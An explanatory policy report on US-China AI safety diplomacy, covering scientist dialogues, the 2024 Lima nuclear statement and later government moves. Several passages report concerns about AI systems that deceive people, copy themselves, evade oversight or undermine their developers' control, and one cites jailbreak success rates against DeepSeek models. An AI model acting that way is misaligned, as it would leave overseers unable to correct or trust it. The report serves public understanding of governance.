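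The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The thirty or so signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two others came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that tests AI systems, advises officials and helps set standards.

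The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, whereas earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future problem. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) summarises their demands as safety assurance from developers, global and verifiable red lines, and research on systems safe by design.

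The red lines had also shifted from restricting abilities towards restricting behaviour. Three of the Beijing lines limit what a system is able to do, so a model that could hack a bank by itself would cross a line even if it were never used. The Shanghai lines prohibit actions instead. The change was probably made because a ban on dangerous abilities becomes hard to defend once ordinary commercial models have some of them.

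### London turns to misuse

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. All four founders took part and signed the declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories asked states to recognise a "common threat" and gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordinating against it. In the full text, which Tsinghua University posted in Chinese and English, loss of control comes up once, in the last paragraph, as one of the later dangers that the trouble with hacking should warn people about.

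The scientists called for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, and to write those levels into law. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Defenders would get early access to new models so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The leading AI countries would share signs of AI-assisted attacks, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders. The scientists expected that within a year non-state groups with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have.

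The scientists and the governments were most likely reacting to the same models, rather than the governments following the scientists. The London signatories observed that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and no one in Washington needed scientists to point out that new models could hack. The scientists drafted the London text four weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Bessent's protocol against rogue actors followed that meeting, but Tsinghua posted the text on 27 May, after the summit. The scientists may also have chosen a subject they thought governments would be willing to discuss.

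### The April 2026 visit and other channels

Three days after the London meeting ended, three Americans arrived in Shanghai to make the argument that appears in the last lines of the London statement. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology had served twice on the staff of the National Security Council. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had been the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Karson Elmgren, a China specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had worked at OpenAI. They spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

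In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe how each of them made a different part of the case. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. Elmgren explained how developers might supervise systems too complex for people to oversee alone, using layers of monitoring, research into models' inner workings, and other AI systems. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on the signs of a coming crisis and then watch for them. Their common message was that neither country could manage loss of control alone, and that cooperating on it would be a strategic choice, not a concession.

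The three visitors concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they neither quoted nor named any Chinese counterpart, so a reader cannot tell whether officials agreed with them about loss of control or only agreed that talking was a good idea. The visit also came too late to be the reason AI was on the agenda for the two presidents' summit. While the three were still in China, The Wall Street Journal reported that AI would be on the agenda and that the Trump administration was monitoring risks ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. That report is better evidence of official American concern than anything in the visitors' own account.

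An older channel deals mainly with military risk. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants published proposals, which Reuters described in a report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Sisson and Jiang, like Xiao, fear an accident that looks like an attack.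 An AI system that exceeds its instructions could cause one, so they treat loss of control more as a cause of war between the two countries than as a threat in itself.

### How the ideas might have reached officials

Some participants have direct access to power, at least in China. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, both signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Just before the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. Hinton also met a vice minister of science. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, although the official summaries do not specify which risks were discussed.

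Zheng Nanning is harder to link to the dialogues. Zheng briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in July warned publicly that AI systems in charge of their own training could go beyond human forecasts and control, which is close to the first Beijing red line. But IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists all the signatories of the first four statements, and Zheng is not among them. The content of the April briefing is not publicly known. Whether or not IDAIS played a part, the worry had reached a scientist whom China's leaders consult.

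Shared vocabulary is easier to check, because one can compare the texts.

| Official text | Backed by | Overlap with the Beijing list |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang's speech at Davos, January 2024 | China | "Red lines" and human control, two months before the list existed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | United States, not China | Self-copying, deception and evasion of oversight |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | China | A general call for "controllability" |
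| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is not on the list |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | China | Testing, emergency response and sharing of threat information |

The official text closest to the Beijing list is from Seoul, and China did not sign it. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) came out four months after the scientists met in Beijing, and its standard of controllability is far looser than a ban on self-copying. None of the safety provisions that Concordia AI lists from the 2025 action plan is a red line. The conference released that plan the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so officials had almost certainly finished it before the scientists signed anything there.

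Two CAICT employees signed the Shanghai statement, endorsing verifiable red lines. That same week, the institute released updated safety commitments for Chinese AI companies to follow, which 22 firms had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the document does not define those risks or include any verifiable red lines.

The common vocabulary is also older than the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the scientists at Ditchley asked for emergency shutdowns, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. China's official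 writing on loss of control became much more detailed in its 2025 safety framework, but the subject was widely discussed by then, so the framework's similarity to the scientists' statements doesn't show whether either borrowed from the other.

The dialogues' influence is clearer at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, both of which the Venice signatories had recommended. The framework covers self-copying, deception, uncontrolled AI research, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, which is most of the Beijing list, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against it. Some of its researchers had signed in Venice, and Concordia AI, whose head signed in Shanghai, helped to write the framework. This overlap is largely why the laboratory put the scientists' ideas into practice.

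Experts can also have drafts ready for when leaders want an agreement. Brookings makes this claim for its own talks in *From Geneva* (2026), arguing that such dialogues can explore new issues before governments have settled positions. The incident channel of September 2026 is the best candidate for an agreement prepared this way. The Venice signatories had proposed incident reporting two years earlier. As officials prepared for the 2026 meeting, Elmgren and Sarah Godek published another draft, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It proposed regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The governments then agreed to a continuing AI dialogue as well as a channel for incidents.

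The scientists' drafts may have improved the details of the emergency line, but officials probably did not need scientists for the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese leaders had already taken it seriously at Woodside in November 2023, and nuclear powers have set up hotlines in response to new dangers since the 1960s. The line was also among the least demanding proposals. Neither government has adopted the proposed audits for market access or the one-third share of research spending. China does require companies to register and test models, as the Ditchley signatories wanted, but Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that the early rules were designed to control information online.

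### Already convinced, and without authority

The signatories may agree because the organisers invited people who agree. The circle is small. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Xue Lan, all regulars at IDAIS, also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), another international expert text, with principles on human oversight and on being able to interrupt AI systems. Because the groups overlap, their statements represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found prominent experts in both countries who feared that AI would escape human control. But they collected public statements, which cannot show how many experts disagree or have no view.

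Governments seem to want different things from experts. The organisers of a 2026 UN meeting on AI governance received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to give top priority to building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first.

The signatories also lack the authority to commit their governments. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings stressing the value of a "green light from the top in China", which scientists cannot give. Sullivan calls private talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. People who favour official talks may still reject what the scientists want from them. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street,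 supports discussion with Beijing but warns that any enforceable limit on American companies would help other countries catch up.

Defenders of the dialogues can answer that the governments are short of expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security and diplomacy. If so, people outside government have to work out what a usable red line would be. The views expressed in the dialogues have also spread beyond the original participants. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described as similar to Anthropic's own.

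The closest precedent is probably Pugwash, the conferences at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Pugwash delegates could not sign treaties either, but historians give them some credit for persuading Soviet officials that missile defences would feed the arms race, the reasoning behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Persuading them took more than a decade and depended on scientists on both sides who could get a hearing from their own governments. The organisers of IDAIS have described sessions with senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none in Washington.

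## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, for the last time as president on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US election. The meeting produced one sentence on nuclear weapons, the most specific point touching on AI the two governments had yet made together.

### The wording

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's readout gives the same statement, except that the presidents "stressed" the need (both readouts are in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*). The difference probably matters little, since the ministry's spokesperson used "affirmed" a day later, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

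The two governments' accounts differ more in the text around the sentence. In the American readout, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, and stressed the need for prudence in developing military AI. Beijing's first readout omitted all of this. It included the nuclear sentence, praise for the Geneva dialogue and the UN resolutions, and a line about AI for good. The spokesperson's overview then added the missing points in nearly the American wording. After Woodside, only the American readout had mentioned danger in connection with AI, so the addition was a real change for Beijing, even though its main readout left these points out.

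The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in their passage on AI, and journalists drew the connection. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) is a fair summary of what the two sides meant, though the published wording would also rule out a launch triggered by a timer or tripwire.

### Where AI could enter a nuclear command system

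Governments run their nuclear forces through a network of sensors, computers, communication links and people called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They use it to learn that they may be under attack, weigh their options, decide, and send orders to their forces. Parts of this network have been automated for decades, and the automated systems have made errors. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm.

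Today's worry is about systems that learn from large amounts of data rather than follow rules programmers wrote in advance. Such systems could be used at several points in nuclear operations, and the Lima sentence clearly covers only one.

| Stage | What AI might do | What could go wrong | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Spot launches in satellite and radar data | It reports an attack that isn't happening, or misses a real one | No |
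| Analysis | Estimate what the enemy intends and brief commanders | It presents a guess as a finding | No |
| Planning | Draw up and rank options for a strike | It leaves out the option to wait | Probably not |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | It starts a war that nobody chose | Yes |
| Launch | Transmit orders, aim and fire | It fires without an order, or at the wrong target | Only if no person gave the order |

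According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, developers have little data to train or test such systems, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores particular threats, and people might not notice until a crisis. Fast output leaves less time for deliberation and diplomacy. Officers under pressure may rely too much on a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

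A calculation with invented numbers shows why the warning stage matters. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. False alarms are about a hundred times as common as real ones, so when the alarm sounds, the probability of an actual attack is about 1%. A president who doesn't know this, and has ten minutes to choose, could retaliate for an attack that never happened, and the decision would still satisfy the Lima sentence because a human controlled it.

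The Western nuclear powers define human control more broadly. The UN resolution discussed below quotes the British and French policy of keeping human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers warning and analysis, and "executing" covers launch. The United States adopted nearly the same words in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which promised to keep a human "in the loop". The agreement between Biden and Xi in Lima was therefore narrower than what the United States already required of its own forces.

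### How China came to agree

American officials had wanted a Chinese commitment for some time. In February 2023 the State Department put the broad formula into a draft declaration on military AI and invited other countries to join, but dropped the nuclear passage from the final version that November. Before the Woodside summit, the press reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they made no such pledge. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments.

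China was reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons at all. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported resistance before Lima. Beijing has long argued that it should not have to join American and Russian arms negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It may have seen even a harmless statement on AI as a way to draw it into those talks.

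The clearest sign of what changed comes from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Both the United States and China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over both informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower sentence that covered only the decision to use them.

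Part of the long negotiation that Sullivan describes may have gone into narrowing the wording, though this is a guess because nobody has published the drafts. A Chinese negotiator would have had an obvious reason to prefer the narrow version, because it leaves China free to use AI in warning and analysis without indicating whether it does.

Private experts may have helped by telling each government what the other was likely to accept. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks had been running for five years by then, with Fu Ying a leading figure on the Chinese side. But the governments didn't need experts to suggest the idea, since the United States, Britain and France had already written it into official policy in 2022.

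### Machine error or runaway AI

Sullivan presented the statement as progress on AI safety, telling reporters in Lima that the leaders had taken "an important step forward today with respect to AI safety and risk" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

That description has some merit. A machine that launched nuclear weapons against its operators' wishes would be an extreme case of loss of control, doing at least "bounded" damage on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. A ban on delegating the launch decision removes one way for this to happen. The statement also came out of the same diplomacy as the Geneva talks. If Beijing was not prepared to discuss runaway AI in general, the nuclear case was the easiest part of it to settle.

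The objection is that the sentence limits what governments hand over to machines, not what AI systems can do. To launch nuclear weapons, a system that had escaped its developers would have to break into a command network or deceive the people who run it. Computer security and sceptical officers are defences against this, but a president's promise to make the final decision is not. The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who were especially worried about escape, had left nuclear launch decisions off their list of red lines.

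Older motives also explain the sentence quite well. *Reading between the lines*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connects it with concern over Russian threats to use nuclear weapons. Political leaders also guard this power closely and avoid sharing it even with their generals. The Chinese leadership keeps especially tight control of its arsenal, so Xi gave up very little by promising not to share that control with a computer. The timing also made a short agreed sentence on a grave subject useful to both sides. Biden was about to leave office and had few other results to show from the meeting, while the Chinese spokesperson's overview dwelt on the change of government in Washington and on China's readiness to work with the next one.

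Fear of machine error in a crisis should by itself lead to rules about warning systems, perhaps a requirement that two independent kinds of sensor confirm an attack, or a promise to tell the other side about false alarms. Fear of AI escaping control should lead to rules that keep advanced models away from command networks, and to joint work on detecting intrusions by AI agents. Biden and Xi announced none of these measures. They restated something that both governments almost certainly did already, which is consistent with either fear and with wanting a diplomatic success. Most likely, the content of the statement came from an old worry about nuclear weapons, and the new attention to AI gave the leaders an occasion to make it and a reason to present it as being about AI.

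### What changed, and what anyone could check

US policy on human control preceded the Lima statement. Three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the accompanying rules barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. In December 2024 Biden signed the annual defence act, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. Congress had been working on the bill for months, so the Lima statement is unlikely to have prompted it. The United States continued with its plans to use AI in other parts of the command system. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, had said in October that AI would help commanders but must never make decisions for them, which is consistent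 with the Lima statement.

China is harder to judge. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, notes that China had never made such a statement before, so the public commitment is itself a change of a kind. But Beijing has announced no new doctrine, law or technical rule with it. According to Pentagon assessments, China has also been building the ability to launch a counterstrike on warning, before incoming missiles land. If so, its commanders will depend more on fast and accurate warning, a stage where using AI is tempting and the Lima sentence doesn't apply.

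Neither side can check the other's compliance. Satellites can count missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but whether a person or a program makes a decision depends on software and procedure. Inspectors who saw an officer with the final say at a command centre console couldn't tell whether the officer ever overrules the machine's advice, and engineers could change the program the day after they left. No government would allow such a visit anyway, because detailed knowledge of its command system would show a rival how to disable it. Fear of losing that system is one thing that might make a leader fire early.

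Outsiders could check some indirect signs:

- published doctrine and law, which are easy to read and easy to ignore;
- reports from exercises or defectors, which reach intelligence agencies and seldom the public;
- notification of false alarms, which neither side promised in Lima.

The lack of verification matters less because neither side usually has a strong reason to cheat. Giving the launch decision to AI gains nothing when a leader has time to decide. A government might see a reason to do it if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch orders to surviving missiles if Moscow had been destroyed, although according to most accounts a few officers in a bunker were still part of the process. A leader with the same fear might be tempted to automate that last step too, and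 probably wouldn't announce it.

Of the four levels, the Lima statement belongs to shared words. The presidents set up no working group to interpret the sentence and exchanged no information about their systems. There is also no agreed definition of "human control", and RSIS lists it among the questions that governments still have to settle.

### The nuclear powers vote at the United Nations

In autumn 2025, Mexico tried to strengthen the principle by drafting a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly took note of the Lima sentence and urged other governments to make similar declarations. It went well beyond that sentence by demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed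 states to publish policies stating that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other governments, voluntarily and as far as security allowed, how they put those policies into practice.

The resolution is not binding, and Mexico deliberately kept its demands small. Mexico's delegate told the United Nations disarmament committee that the resolution would cost nothing and would create no new mechanism or process (*First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, with no nuclear-armed state voting for it.

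The Assembly adopted two other texts on military AI the same day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote totals and the votes against.

| Resolution | For / against / abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 / 9 / 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167 / 5 / 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
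| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 / 6 / 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also opposed the nuclear text. India and Pakistan abstained along with China. According to RSIS, Russia thought the subject should go first to the nuclear powers, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China's reasoning was similar to theirs.

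These votes are weak evidence about whether any of these governments would let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France voted against a text that approvingly quotes their own policy of human control. The nuclear powers refused to give other countries a role in supervising their command systems, and they refused a demand that applied to the whole system, including parts the Lima statement did not cover. The United States and China could therefore both withhold support without contradicting what their presidents had agreed.

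Some of the criticism was technical and came from friendlier countries. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland explained that it had voted in favour but thought the text confused ordinary digital faults with dangers specific to AI, and might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. The Swiss delegate also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. A better warning system could, for example, have prevented the false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge in 1983. Japan abstained, asking for more balance between risk and opportunity. Egypt, by contrast, complained that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support the text.

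The American vote on the second resolution is better evidence of the direction of policy. In 2024 the United States had supported a similar text, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), which affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. In 2025 it was one of five countries to vote no. Klare quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The 2025 resolution's main practical step was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva.

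The American delegation told the committee that China and Russia were the obstacle to disarmament because they refused to engage in meaningful arms control, and that China was building up its forces rapidly and opaquely. That complaint also applies to the Lima statement, because a country's promise about how it controls its nuclear weapons is worth less when it won't discuss the size of its arsenal.

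### A Coruña and Shenzhen

REAIM's third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support than the second. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, a list of principles for military AI. Neither the United States nor China did, though both had signed the document at the first summit in The Hague three years earlier. The US position had changed more since the second summit, in Seoul, where the United States supported the text and China refused it.

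The nuclear powers' own diplomacy has moved no faster. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The declaration mentions neither AI nor human control of nuclear weapons.

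The declaration's nuclear point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI in command systems would be an obvious subject for it, since the United States and China have already agreed on a sentence about human control and Russia has a history with Perimeter. But the leaders set no date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

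The three-power text leaves out AI, but that does not necessarily mean Washington and Beijing have dropped the principle. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Russia's position is more worrying, because it opposed all three UN resolutions in 2025 and took no part in the Lima statement.

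Two weeks after Shenzhen, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York with an appeal to keep those weapons under human control because of the risks of AI (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). None of the nuclear powers attended.

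## 2025: Washington turns away from safety talks while Beijing writes about loss of control

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025, two months after the Lima statement, and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI that day. For about fifteen months, the order had required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. It covered models that could help people make weapons or mount cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control by deceiving people.

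Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, arguing that the order held back innovation, so the repeal is weak evidence of what the new officials thought about losing control of AI. The replacement order, signed three days later, made American dominance in AI the official goal and called for an action plan. It mentions neither loss of control nor China, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems, on inauguration day. Trump soon called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

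### Paris

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance went further and told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges (2025) quotes this qualification with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

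Vice President Vance was worried about a rival's AI rather than AI that nobody controls. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spy on people and spread propaganda, and promised that the administration would block them. He didn't name China there, but the reference was clear.

China and 60 other countries signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused, Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025). Nine months earlier in Seoul, the United States had signed the ministerial statement on models that evade oversight, but China had not.

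The reversal was less dramatic than it looks. The Paris statement dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and trust, and a government could sign it without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the text did not address national security enough. China gave up nothing by signing, and its signature put it on the side of France, India and most of the developing countries present. The clearest loss was the summits as a venue, since they had been one of the few places where American and Chinese officials discussed frontier risks.

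### A renamed institute and a plan to win

The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Lutnick said people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported.

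The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). All three are mainly misuse risks. The word "demonstrable" also made it harder to include loss of control, since in mid-2025 the evidence for that risk came almost entirely from laboratory tests. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the more hopeful view that the institute's core mission continued under another name. That view has some support, since the centre stayed in the same agency and went on testing models with companies that volunteered.

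Its job towards China was to investigate, and it found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, cites US government research in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard methods of getting round safeguards worked on DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones. The essay treats these figures as a reason to help China test its models better, whereas Lutnick saw them as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI.

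On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had asked for, under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), shows that the administration had not dropped the subject of control. The administration conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes it hard to predict what a system will do. It proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund work on interpretability (finding out why a model does what it does) and on "AI control systems".

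The administration justified this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". It wanted control so that the armed forces could rely on AI, and the plan does not discuss models that resist or escape human control. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) objected that the plan leaves out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, the systems on which most arguments about severe loss of control depend.

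The plan treats China as an opponent. One heading is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and other items call for intelligence on foreign frontier projects, tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Yet one passage comes close to presenting AI risks as a common threat. It says that American models lead the field, so the risks in them are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". An advocate of cooperation could have used this point to argue for warning the adversary, but the administration proposed studying the risks for national defence.

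In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". At the same meeting, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, asked that AI stay under human control at all times. Both remarks appear in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. But Ma's safety concerns were autonomous weapons, arms races and terrorists, not AI systems escaping their makers' control.

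### Beijing's new bodies and plans

Around the time of the Paris summit, China launched a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a research network, a more accurate description because it links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Foreign Affairs essay suggests its members as partners for the United States because they combine technical knowledge with closeness to power.

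Two months later, on 25 April 2025, the Communist Party's Politburo held the study session on AI at which the scientist Zheng Nanning lectured. Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. He also called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, so the leaders did not want to slow down, whatever they had learned about the dangers.

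On 26 July, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xi later said the organisation's purpose was to collaborate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Fudan University's centre for global AI governance presents the action plan chiefly as a way to give developing countries open models, infrastructure and training. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would represent China and its allies abroad and displace the safety association as China's main vehicle. That would replace a group of technical experts with a body built for diplomacy and development.

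### What the September framework says

The most detailed official Chinese text on loss of control, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, came out on 15 September 2025. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre produced it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is non-binding technical guidance.

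The first version, from September 2024, already included an extreme scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. The second version keeps the warning that AI could replicate itself to a point beyond human control, as the Foreign Affairs essay paraphrases it. It also adds principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which calls for control systems at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", which would halt a system at once. The quotations come from *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment.

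The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe misuse. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a model how to build them. Anyone who counts mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents will therefore overstate the worry about runaway AI.

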